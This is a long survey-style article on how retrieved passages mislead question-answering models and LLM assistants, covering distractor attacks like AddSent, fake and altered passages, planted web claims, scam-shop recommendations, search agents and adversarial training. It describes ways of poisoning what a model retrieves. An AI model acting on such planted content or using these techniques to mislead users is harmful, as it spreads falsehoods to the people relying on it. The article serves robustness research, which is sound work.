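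The losses also look smaller in F1 than they might to a user. Zhao and colleagues calculate F1 over whole answers, so a model that lists one true and one false answer has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Under EM, that response scores zero, and GPT-5.1's score fell 33% on the multi-step questions.

The Nixon example shows how little an editor has to change to mislead a model. The question asks where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. Answering it requires linking the quotation to Nixon, then Nixon to New York City. The false text doesn't change the first link but gives Los Angeles as the place of death. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step, it identified the contradiction but chose Los Angeles because the text gave more detail than the database entry.

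### Would human edits do better on deeper questions?

If human edits didn't stand out only because SQuAD's questions are shallow, human-written fakes should cause a larger share of errors on questions that need deeper reasoning. No one appears to have published a repeat of the error-source count on multi-step questions. Pan and colleagues recommend testing questions with deeper reasoning, and they warn that their results may overstate how much machine-made fakes mislead models in general. The HotpotQA and 2026 studies can't settle the matter because none includes fake passages written by people.

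One of Bhuiya and colleagues' comparisons comes close to testing the prediction. Some of their false chains depend on a changed name, such as a different developer, and others on a changed ordinary word, such as "playoff" for "home". The second kind resembles the subtle edits that Pan and colleagues say people make. For most of the models, the two kinds did not differ significantly in the harm they caused. This is evidence against the prediction, but it is weak because GPT-4 wrote both kinds and the change affects a condition in the question rather than the answer itself.

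There is also reason to expect name swaps to keep working even when questions take more steps. In the Warrier example, a program only needs to change "Mumbai" to "Delhi" in the article on Tata Consultancy Services. The question still takes two steps, and a model that performs both correctly will answer "Delhi". If a program has a 40% chance of changing any given fact in the passages, it has a 40% chance of changing the last fact in a chain, whether the chain has one step or four.

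People could have an advantage over the program at the earlier steps. If the program again has a 40% chance of changing each fact, it changes at least one fact in 64% of two-step chains (1 − 0.6²) and 78% of three-step chains (1 − 0.6³). But many of these extra changes wouldn't produce a false answer. If the program gives Warrier a different employer, the false chain stops unless another passage includes the location of that employer's headquarters. A person can write the missing passage, but a program that edits each passage separately normally can't.

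On deeper questions, human-written fakes might therefore outperform BART-FG's, as the hypothesis predicts. That would not mean that people write better fakes than machines in general, since GPT-4 wrote connected false chains for Bhuiya and colleagues with only a prompt.

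## Do large language models still believe fake passages?

Large language models still repeat false answers from passages, including answers they could have corrected from memory. In *FutureBench*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 43% of the time on questions about events from before its training data ended, and 92% of the time on questions about later events. Results vary widely between studies, partly because the prompts differ and some researchers count a refusal to answer as a failure.

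### When a passage contradicts a memorised answer

Longpre and colleagues use the term "knowledge conflict" for a contradiction between a passage and what a model learned in training. In one of their examples, a program changes a passage about the First World War so that the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Asked whom the United States fought, the model still answers "Germany", which is true but no longer supported by the passage.

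Their memorisation ratio measures this behaviour on questions that the model answered correctly before the passage was altered:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model still gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the planted one. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote one of Longpre and colleagues' results, in which the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the planted answer 47% of the time:

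M_R = 17 / (17 + 47) = 27%

The ratio leaves out the remaining 36% of questions, on which the model gave neither answer, so a low ratio doesn't mean the model read the altered passage well.

Longpre and colleagues treat a high ratio as a fault, but it protects the user if the passage is a fake.

Longpre and colleagues trained four versions of T5, ranging from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on Natural Questions. On questions whose answers also appeared in the training data, the ratio rose with model size from less than 15% to at least 50%. It also rose for the largest models on questions whose answers did not appear there. A likely reason is that larger models remember more answers.

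Better retrieval during training had the opposite effect. When Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on passages from different positions in the search results, the ratio was lower the more often those passages contained the answer. If the training passages often lack the answer, the model can only get the question right by memorising the answer, so it learns to rely less on the text. Training on altered passages also lowers the ratio.

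These results don't show that today's much larger models rely even more on memorised answers. In its final stage of training, T5 had memorised answers from the same dataset that supplied the test, and Chen and colleagues found that most of the memorised knowledge in their own reader came from that stage. A modern assistant also receives instructions on how to use the passage.

### A hundred passages, some of them altered

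Chen and colleagues argue that testing with a single passage is unrealistic because most systems retrieve many. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can combine evidence from 100 passages. When they replaced the answer in every passage, the memorisation ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. The retrieved passages contained the correct answer for nearly 90% of questions, so the reader had learned in training to copy from them.

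Chen and colleagues then varied how many passages they altered. Of the 100 retrieved for each question, an average of 16.7 mentioned the answer in Natural Questions and 21.5 in TriviaQA. They replaced the answer in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these, again using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the replacement.

With a random 25% altered, only about 8% of the model's answers changed. They plot the 75% condition without stating its value. The results for 50% and 100% were:

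| Passages altered | Natural Questions, original answer | Natural Questions, planted answer | TriviaQA, original answer | TriviaQA, planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 25% | 59% | 15% |
| 100% | 2% | 65% | 5% | 53% |

If the model had no preference, it would give the two answers equally often when half of the passages were altered. Instead, it gave the original answer twice as often on Natural Questions and almost four times as often on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses its memory to choose between the two answers. But the planted answers were random names, dates and numbers, which may have fitted their passages badly. The preference for the original answer was weaker when they used more realistic alternatives, so memory may explain only part of the preference.

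The model often kept its original answer even when most passages were false. In another test, Chen and colleagues altered every passage except the three that the model attended to most. On Natural Questions, the model still gave the original answer 69% of the time and the planted answer 12% of the time, although false passages outnumbered true ones by more than four to one on average. Altering the highest-ranked quarter of the passages changed about 30% of the answers, nearly four times as many as altering a random quarter. A few fakes at the top of the search results can therefore do more harm than many further down.

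The model also often still gave an answer after an edit had removed the support for it without supplying a different answer. One such edit changes a sentence about the Buffalo Bills to "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". When Chen and colleagues negated every sentence that contained the answer, the model still gave that answer 71% of the time. Jia and Liang described this overstability in much older reading-comprehension models.

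### Two options and one false passage

The first chat models followed false passages far more readily. *RECALL* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested four open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. The models had to choose between the true answer and a planted one. On questions about historical events, they were right 90% to 97% of the time when given only the original passage, 59% to 63% with no passage, and 13% to 16% when given only the false passage.

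Liu and colleagues report that the false passages misled the models on 81% to 85% of the questions they had answered correctly without a passage. This overstates how much knowledge the passages overrode, because guessing between two options is right half of the time. Llama 2 13B scored 62% without a passage. It could reach that score by knowing 24% of the answers and guessing the rest:

0.24 + 0.76 / 2 = 0.62

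Most of its "known" answers may therefore have been lucky guesses. The location of the false detail mattered far more than its presence. Edits that left the answer unchanged misled the models on only 4% to 9% of these questions.

### Fooled, or following instructions?

Fasolino tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with three passages per question. The prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Fasolino counted the model as fooled if it answered correctly from the unaltered passages but not from the altered ones.

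| Passages altered | Fooled | Repeated a planted detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| One | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Two | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| Three | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The 72% includes refusals, so it overstates how gullible the model was. With all three passages altered, the model declined to answer about four times as often as it repeated a planted detail. The last two columns overlap because more than half of the answers that repeated a planted detail also declined to commit to it. Those two columns also cover all runs, while the first column covers only questions the model had answered correctly before the change.

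The kind of edit also mattered. The model repeated swapped names in 15.2% of runs and swapped numbers in another 15.2%, but it repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%.

The increase from row to row is only approximate. The editing rules often found nothing to change, so each row contains a different mix of questions. The 95% confidence interval for the last row is also wide, from 52% to 92%.

Two control experiments show how closely the model followed the instruction to rely on the context. When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. When it received no passages and could use what it had learned in training, it answered 83.7% correctly.

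The same instruction makes the fooled rate hard to interpret. If a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, based only on a document that places it in Madrid, then "Madrid" is the answer the user requested. A model may give that answer without believing it, and a model that refuses to answer may have detected the error. To test gullibility, researchers would have to request the true answer and let the model reject the passages.

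### Known answers lost with clean passages

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) used a prompt closer to that, telling models to use three retrieved passages and, if they conflicted, to "choose the most reliable information". The test had 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Without any passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. The table gives the share of these correctly answered questions that each model got wrong when given the passages.

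| False passages among the three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Most of the loss occurred even with clean passages. GPT-4o lost 28 of the 74 answers it knew when the passages were clean and 42 when three were false, so the false passages added only 14. A program chose the clean passages by searching Wikipedia for the question and its correct answer, and some may not have contained enough evidence. Llama did slightly better with three false passages than with two, but the difference is about one question.

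The false passages also made wrong answers sound more certain. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of wrong answers as hedged (0), neutral (1) or definite (2). GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Because the scale ends at 2, the average with clean passages was at most 0.4, so at least 60% of those wrong answers were hedged. With false passages, GPT-4o usually stated its mistakes as facts. In one example, a model that had correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion changed its answer to 97 billion.

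### GPT-5.1 and other recent models

*FutureBench* separates questions by date, which helps show how much memory protects a model from false passages. A model could have learned about events from before its training cutoff, but not about later ones. The table shows the share of false passages for which each model gave the planted answer, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one called "Verify".

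| Model and questions | Ordinary prompt | "Verify" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, earlier events | 82.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.1, earlier events | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, later events | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.1, later events | 92.0% | 91.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.1 resisted false passages about earlier events much better than GPT-4.1 mini. Its advantage almost disappeared for later events, where neither model had prior knowledge to check the passage against. Following the passage is reasonable in that case, so the 92% measures how vulnerable users are to false passages, not poor judgement by the model.

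The "Verify" prompt made GPT-5.1 more likely to accept falsehoods about earlier events. Its acceptance rate rose by 37.3 percentage points on questions it had answered correctly without a passage, compared with 13.9 points on the other questions. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, so the prompt made the model worse at telling true passages from false ones rather than just more trusting. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7, the prompt lowered acceptance of false answers from 71.6% to 60.9%, but also lowered accuracy with true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%.

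GPT-5.1 also did better when the true answer was available alongside the false text, as in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

According to *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), subtle changes to numbers misled models far more reliably than implausible ones in an earlier benchmark called ClashEval. In a case study of GPT-5, *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated evidence increased the model's belief in a false claim and also changed the advice it gave afterwards.

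Recent models do use their memory when retrieval merely misses the right pages. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models five retrieved documents per question and a prompt that encouraged them to admit when they didn't know. When the search had missed the right pages for questions a model could answer without documents, GPT-5 answered 87.9% correctly and the open model gpt-oss-120b 90.0%. The four models without built-in reasoning scored between 68.2% and 77.8%.

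These documents were incomplete or irrelevant rather than false, so the scores don't measure resistance to fake passages. They do suggest that the strict prompt largely caused Llama's constant refusals in Fasolino's control experiment, although the models also differ.

### When suspicion goes too far

A model can also distrust a document too much. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models accurately report a source's claims, even when they have reason to disagree with them. With a direct prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet accurately reported the claims of 66.7% of the documents that conflicted with the accepted view. When it reasoned step by step, the figure fell to 10.3%, and the model often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment.

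Claude also resisted true claims. With step-by-step reasoning, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the sources that made correct claims, partly because some of those claims were counterintuitive. Such a model would resist many fake passages but would be a poor choice for summarising a surprising but genuine report.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that no fixed rule can solve this problem, because the reliability of both sources varies. Models tend to be right about well-known subjects and unreliable on obscure ones. Suppose the passage is right with probability p and the model's memory with probability m, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right. The odds in favour of the passage are then:

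p(1 − m) / [(1 − p)m]

Suppose passages are right 90% of the time, and the model remembers a famous fact correctly 95% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds of the passage being right rather than memory are 0.045 to 0.095, so memory is about twice as likely to be right. For an obscure fact that the model remembers correctly only 30% of the time, the odds are 0.63 to 0.03, or 21 to 1 in favour of the passage. A model that always trusts the passage therefore makes the wrong choice on the famous fact, and one that always trusts its memory makes the wrong choice on the obscure one.

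*Don't Pick a Winner* uses a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and varies whether the context is right, wrong, missing or mixed. Across thirteen methods and two underlying models, fixed rules did worse than a choice that took the context's likely quality into account. Measuring how strongly the two sources disagree doesn't show which one is wrong, because the disagreement is equally large either way.

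### Can a model report which source it used?

Users could judge an answer better if the model could tell them whether the answer came from the document or from memory. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in four open models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, such as "The capital of France is Tokyo", and answered a question about it. The prompt told the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew. The researchers then asked the model whether its answer had come from "context" or "knowledge".

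The model might answer the second question by referring back to the document, or it might use information saved from its earlier computation. As a language model processes text, it stores numbers for each word in a cache and uses them to process later words. Afendulev and colleagues edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

Removing the document from the cache, or replacing it with another, never changed the report. The researchers then replaced the part of the cache that covered the question and answer with the same part from a run with identical wording, in which the model had read a different kind of document. In every case they counted, the report matched that other run. The models therefore relied on a trace of how they had processed the question and answer rather than consulting the document again.

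This doesn't show that the reports are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model had given both the expected answer and the expected report, to measure the effect of their edits. The trace may also record only that a supporting document was available, whether or not the model used it. If the document and the model's memory both give Paris as the capital of France, the expected report is "context", even though the answer could have come from memory.

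The same kind of internal signal affects the answer itself. In the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues shifted the stored numbers towards the pattern for memory while the model was answering. This switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document to memory, although the prompt told the models to use the document. Shifting the numbers the other way switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document, even when the prompt warned that the document might contain errors.

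### Contradictions in real search results

Most of these experiments use falsehoods that researchers wrote. The QACC dataset, from *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, instead uses real Google results, which conflict for about a quarter of its questions. Three language models received one worked example and an instruction to give a short, direct answer. The experiment left out questions for which annotators found no correct answer in the results. The exact-match (EM) scores were:

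| Model | Results agree | Results conflict | Points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.1 | 42.5 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0 | 42.5 | 9.5 |

The test set has about 200 conflicting questions, so each difference has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, and the ranking of the models is uncertain. The contradictions may also not explain the whole difference, because "how" questions are often harder to answer in a few words, and "how" questions produced conflicting results almost 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for "who" questions.

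Telling the models to follow the majority lowered GPT-4o mini's score on the conflicting questions and raised the other two models' scores, each by less than 3 points. Keeping only results from trusted sources gave no improvement.

A second test in the same paper used entity substitution on ten Google results per question. When the program altered half the results, Phi-3's EM fell from 30.3 to 25.9. This loss is smaller than the difference in the table, but the two tests used different questions, so it isn't clear that real contradictions are more harmful.

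### Agents that can keep searching

A search agent, a language model that decides what to look up and when to stop, often doesn't check a suspicious page against others. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results in a simulated web. The accuracy of six frontier models fell sharply, even though they had unlimited access to true pages. They searched barely more than they did without the false article, and their confidence poorly matched their accuracy.

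True pages can mislead agents too. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions so that their answers changed, then added true documents about the rewritten questions to the agents' search results. Accuracy on the original questions fell by an average of 5.9 points across twelve model-benchmark combinations, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. Much like Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, the added documents correctly answer a similar question. Some of an agent's errors on fake pages may therefore come from confusing similar questions rather than from trusting the pages too much.

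### Assistants in everyday use

Researchers rarely test deployed assistants by publishing falsehoods, because real users might find them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) instead adds misleading documents to a private copy of an agent's search results. Most evidence about deployed assistants comes from journalists, fact-checkers and companies, who test the whole product and often can't see which pages or instructions the underlying model received.

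*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the clearest case of a planted claim, in which a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. He had made this up as an experiment. Such a claim is especially easy to plant because a model is unlikely to have learned anything that contradicts it and few other pages would mention the subject.

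Scam shops are a more harmful example. Landymore reports that the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real shops, revived defunct ones or sold imitations. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user against it. The problem was worst for smaller brands, which fits the pattern that models are easier to mislead about obscure subjects.

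Assistants did better with well-known propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

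A published correction doesn't always stop chatbots from giving false information. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave false information both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims.

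## Does training on altered passages make readers robust?

A reader that trains on altered passages gets much better at handling the same kind of alteration. Whether it also copes with new kinds depends largely on how varied the training examples are. However, training a reader to follow altered passages also makes it easier to mislead with false ones.

### Retraining on AddSent

Jia and Liang tested whether BiDAF could learn to ignore AddSent's distractor sentences by meeting them in training. Having people correct a sentence for every SQuAD training question would have cost too much, so they used the program's raw sentences. They combined these examples with the original training data and trained BiDAF from scratch. Its F1 scores were:

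| Training | Unaltered passages | AddSent | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| With AddSent examples | 75.1 | 70.4 | 39.2 |

AddSentMod is nearly the same attack as AddSent, but it puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. BiDAF gained 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on AddSentMod, so about a seventh of the improvement carried over.

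Jia and Liang suggest that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. It can't have ignored the last sentence of every passage, because some SQuAD answers are in last sentences and its score on the original passages hardly fell. More likely, it learned to reject a last sentence that closely resembles the question. That rule works on all the altered training examples and doesn't require comparing the meanings of the question and the sentence.

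AddSentMod changes the distractor's position and the fake answers together, so it can't show which of them BiDAF had relied on more. Wang and Bansal (2018) changed them one at a time in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, using a stronger version of BiDAF. After training on AddSent examples, this model scored 79.6 on AddSent. Moving the distractor to the front lowered its score to 52.0, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it to 46.9. Position therefore accounted for about 28 of the 33 points lost.

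### Varying the position and the fake answers

Wang and Bansal's own training method, AddSentDiverse, removes both clues. It inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and takes the fake answer from any SQuAD training answer of the right type. These examples made up 20% of the training data. The F1 scores were:

| Training data | Original passages | Distractor at end | Distractor at front | Random position | Front, new fake answers |
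|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Compared with AddSent training, training on the varied examples lowered the score by 2.6 points on the original attack and raised it by 30.2 on the version with a new position and new fake answers. Most of the gain came from random placement. When the training distractors always came first, the reader scored 79.8 with distractors at the front and 60.2 with them at the end. When the training distractors were always in the middle, it scored between 74 and 75 in both positions.

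The test attacks differ from the training examples only in the distractor's position and its fake answers, both of which varied in training. They all use AddSent's method of turning a question into a statement. A score of 77 is therefore good evidence that the reader no longer depends on those two clues, but weak evidence that it can handle distractors built another way.

Wang and Bansal also gave the reader two extra inputs for each word, marking whether the other text contains a synonym or an antonym of it. With ordinary training, these raised the AddSent score by only 2.2 points. With AddSentDiverse training, they raised it from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered most of the score lost on original passages. The gain with ordinary training was probably small because overlooking an antonym rarely leads to a wrong answer on ordinary SQuAD passages, so the reader learns little about using the new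 inputs. However, the inputs come from WordNet, the same database that AddSent uses to choose its antonyms, so the benefit might be smaller against a person who changes the meaning in a different way.

Distractors explain only a minority of the remaining errors. The final reader took its answer from the added sentence in a third of these errors, and nearly two thirds were on questions it had already got wrong without a distractor.

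Readers can also improve without training on distractors. One method leaves the text unchanged and makes small, harmful changes to the numbers that represent the words. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) found that this raised the F1 of RoBERTa-base on AddSent and AddOneSent by about 5%, and a refined version added about 1% more. The gain is much smaller than AddSentDiverse's, but all of it is transfer, because the reader was never trained on the attack.

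### Rival documents for multi-step questions

For HotpotQA, Jiang and Bansal adopted Wang and Bansal's random placement. They trained their readers on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with AddDoc's rival documents, which offer a false answer to a reader that skips the first step. They then tested the readers with more rival documents than in training. The exact-match (EM) scores before and after this training were:

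| Reader | Ordinary documents | Four rival documents | Eight rival documents, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 → 41.55 | 26.67 → 37.65 | 34.14 |
| One-step, marks supporting sentences | 43.12 → 45.12 | 34.00 → 44.65 | 43.42 |
| Two-step | 47.68 → 45.71 | 34.71 → 40.72 | 37.26 |
| Two-step, marks supporting sentences | 46.41 → 47.08 | 32.30 → 46.87 | 44.28 |

Putting the rival documents first changed the trained readers' scores by no more than 0.3 points. Doubling the number of rival documents lowered the scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points. The training transferred much better here than BiDAF's did to AddSentMod, although the new tests again use documents from the same program.

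The readers that also learned to mark supporting sentences benefited most. After training, they did almost as well with four rival documents as with ordinary ones, while the other two readers still lost 4 to 5 points. An altered example on its own shows the reader only that its answer was wrong. The marked sentences also show which evidence leads to the right answer, so the reader has less opportunity to learn a new shortcut.

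After training, the basic one-step reader failed less often, but in the same way. Its answer included text from a rival document in 95.4% of failures, almost the same share as before.

### Questions written to defeat a model

People can supply more variety than a program with fixed rules. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions that a reader would get wrong. A worker saw a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The reader then answered, and the worker tried again if the two answers had an F1 above 40%. Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 training questions against each of three readers, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4% of their attempts and RoBERTa in 44.0%.

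The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on SQuAD alone and after adding questions from one of these sets.

| Training data | SQuAD questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| With questions against BiDAF | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| With questions against RoBERTa | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |

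Training on questions written to fool BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score by 5.4 points on questions of the same kind and by 15.7 points on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself. With AddSent, by contrast, nearly all the gain was on the attack used in training. The workers' questions used paraphrase, comparison and background knowledge, so no single clue would have been enough to answer them. RoBERTa also had more room to improve on the questions written to fool it.

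Which questions fool a reader depends partly on the random starting point of its training. The RoBERTa model that workers wrote the test questions against had an F1 of 5.9 on them, while copies trained on the same SQuAD data from different starting points averaged 26.7. The table uses 26.7 as its baseline, so the gains it shows from training on the new questions don't include this difference.

A weak reader may be unable to learn from hard examples. BiDAF's F1 on questions written to fool it rose only from 21.3 to 24.4 after training on SQuAD and 10,000 such questions. Replacing ordinary examples with hard ones can also lower scores on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 ordinary questions, but 72.1 after training on 10,000 questions written to fool it. Keeping the full SQuAD training set in the training data prevented this drop.

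A later project tested the method by having people try to fool the retrained reader. This is a stricter test than a modified program, because people can adapt and look for whatever weakness is left. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) used a program to expand the human-written questions into a much larger training set. Crowdworkers then fooled the resulting reader in 8.8% of their attempts, compared with 17.6% for a reader trained without the synthetic questions.

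All the passages in these experiments are genuine, though. The training makes the reader better at finding the answer a passage gives, but even a reader that does this perfectly will return the false answer from a fake passage.

### Learning to say that there is no answer

The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 also provide training examples in which matching words mislead. Tran and colleagues found that training on these questions made readers more robust to distractors only if the readers had to give an answer. In that case, F1 on passages with a distractor rose from 63.8 to 69.6 for BERT and from 68.6 to 75.8 for SpanBERT, and RoBERTa had a similar gain.

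Some of the benefit carried over to other datasets. On five of them, with distractors added, the three readers averaged 42.3 after training on SQuAD 2.0 and 39.3 after training on the original SQuAD. The average fell only on HotpotQA, and only because SpanBERT's score dropped. SpanBERT's HotpotQA score also fell without distractors, from 66.2 to 51.9, so the cause wasn't a new weakness to the attack.

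Forcing the reader to answer is reasonable on a benchmark where every passage contains an answer. In a system with a retriever, the reader would also have to answer when the search missed the right page. But if the reader can still abstain, the training has introduced a new way to make it fail, because Tran and colleagues' negation sentences can make it abstain when the passage contains the answer. SpanBERT's fall to 28.6 showed this.

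### Training a reader to trust the passage

Before training on fake passages, researchers have to decide what the reader should learn. They don't have this problem with distractors, because the true passage is still there and they agree on the correct answer. Longpre and colleagues wanted T5 to rely on the passage instead of on memorised answers. For every retrieved training passage in which their program could replace the answer, they made a copy with a random answer of the same type and trained T5 to return the new answer. The copies made the Natural Questions training set 25% larger.

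The table shows the effect on EM with unaltered passages and on the memorisation ratio, which measures how often T5 returns the original answer instead of the planted one.

| Test questions | Memorisation ratio | EM, unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, answer not seen in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9 → 40.0 |
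| NewsQA | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4 → 25.8 |

T5 lost 6.0 points on the training questions, probably because it could no longer score by returning memorised answers. It gained 7.1 points on questions whose answers it had never seen. The memorisation ratio on those questions was only 1.5% before training on altered passages, so the gain can't come from T5 returning the original answer less often. The gain could instead come from T5 giving fewer answers memorised from other questions, which the ratio excludes because they match neither the original nor the planted answer.

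Substitution may not explain all of the improvement, because every altered copy contains its answer, while many of the retrieved passages don't. Longpre and colleagues found separately that T5 relies less on memory when more of its training passages contain the answer. A control that added unaltered copies of the same passages would show how much the false answers contribute.

### Why the same training makes false passages more harmful

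Longpre and colleagues observe that memorised answers may give some accidental protection against misinformation. Their training on altered passages removes most of that protection. When T5 gave either the original or the planted answer to a training question with an altered passage, it gave the original about 30% of the time before this training and 3% afterwards.

A simple calculation shows when this exchange is worthwhile. Consider only cases in which the passage and the reader's memory disagree and one of them is right. Let r be the share of these cases in which the passage is right, and let φ be the share in which the reader follows the passage. Then:

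accuracy = rφ + (1 − r)(1 − φ)

If training raises φ from φ₁ to φ₂ and changes nothing else, accuracy changes by:

(2r − 1)(φ₂ − φ₁)

Training raises accuracy if the passage is right in more than half of disagreements and lowers it if the passage is right in fewer. Ignoring answers that matched neither version, T5's φ on the training questions rose from 70.5% to 97.4%. With that increase, accuracy would rise by 21.5 points if the passages were up-to-date pages that were right in 90% of disagreements. It would fall by 16.1 points if an attacker had planted many of the passages and only 20% were right.

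The calculation assumes that the reader follows true and false passages equally often. Training can avoid the trade-off only by teaching the reader to tell them apart, for example by using the passage's date or source, or a detector trained alongside the reader. Substitution training does not encourage this, because it always rewards the reader for following the altered passage.

Training on altered passages may even teach a reader to overlook signs of falsehood. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents 99,094 examples, built from SQuAD and TriviaQA, for training language models to follow the passage. In one, the passage says the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the correct response is "Amritsar". A careful person would take the mismatch between city and state as evidence of an error, but a model that does so loses credit in this training.

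Ju and colleagues checked 200 examples automatically, and all of them passed. The checks test whether the new name is present, the old one is gone and the length is similar, but not whether the passage makes sense. Ju and colleagues have left training and testing a model on the examples to future work, so the effect of any passages that don't make sense is unknown.

Each record contains both the original and the altered answer, so the same collection could also train models to resist altered passages. The example about Soul would then have "Chicago" as the correct answer.

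In COFFEQA, Kehelella and Dutta aim instead to make a small model imitate a larger one from very few examples. They train the small model on real passages paired with altered copies. With 32 pairs, this raised the average exact-match score of small T5 models on TriviaQA by 8.77 points over training on real passages alone.

They also give a geometric argument for using pairs. Treat each passage as a point in space, and call a model's boundary the set of points where it finds the true and the altered answer equally likely. Suppose that the two passages in each pair are at most α apart, that the pairs cover both models' boundaries to within a distance ε, and that the small model gives the same answer as the large one on every passage in the pairs. Then:

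greatest distance between the two boundaries ≤ α + ε

The small model then changes its answer at nearly the same points as the large one. This helps if the large model judges passages well, but if false passages mislead the large model, they would mislead the small one too. The filter described earlier makes this more likely because it keeps an altered passage only if the large model accepted the new answer. The small model is therefore never trained on an example in which the large one rejected a false passage.

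### Fine-tuning on hard distracting passages

A direct test of the conflict would train one model, then measure whether it accepts passages that correct an outdated memory and whether it rejects passages that contradict a correct one. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) comes close by testing fine-tuned models both with and without a passage that contains the answer.

They first needed a way to find the most misleading passages. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is:

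distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

A distracting passage counts as hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2. Hard passages also reduce accuracy more than weak ones when the right passage is present. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered 81.1% of questions correctly with only the right passage, 80.1% with a weak distracting passage added, and 75.2% with a hard one added.

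A retriever supplied some hard passages, and a language model wrote others. One of the model-written passages calls it a misconception that Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B answered with that film, although another passage correctly named *Honeysuckle Rose*.

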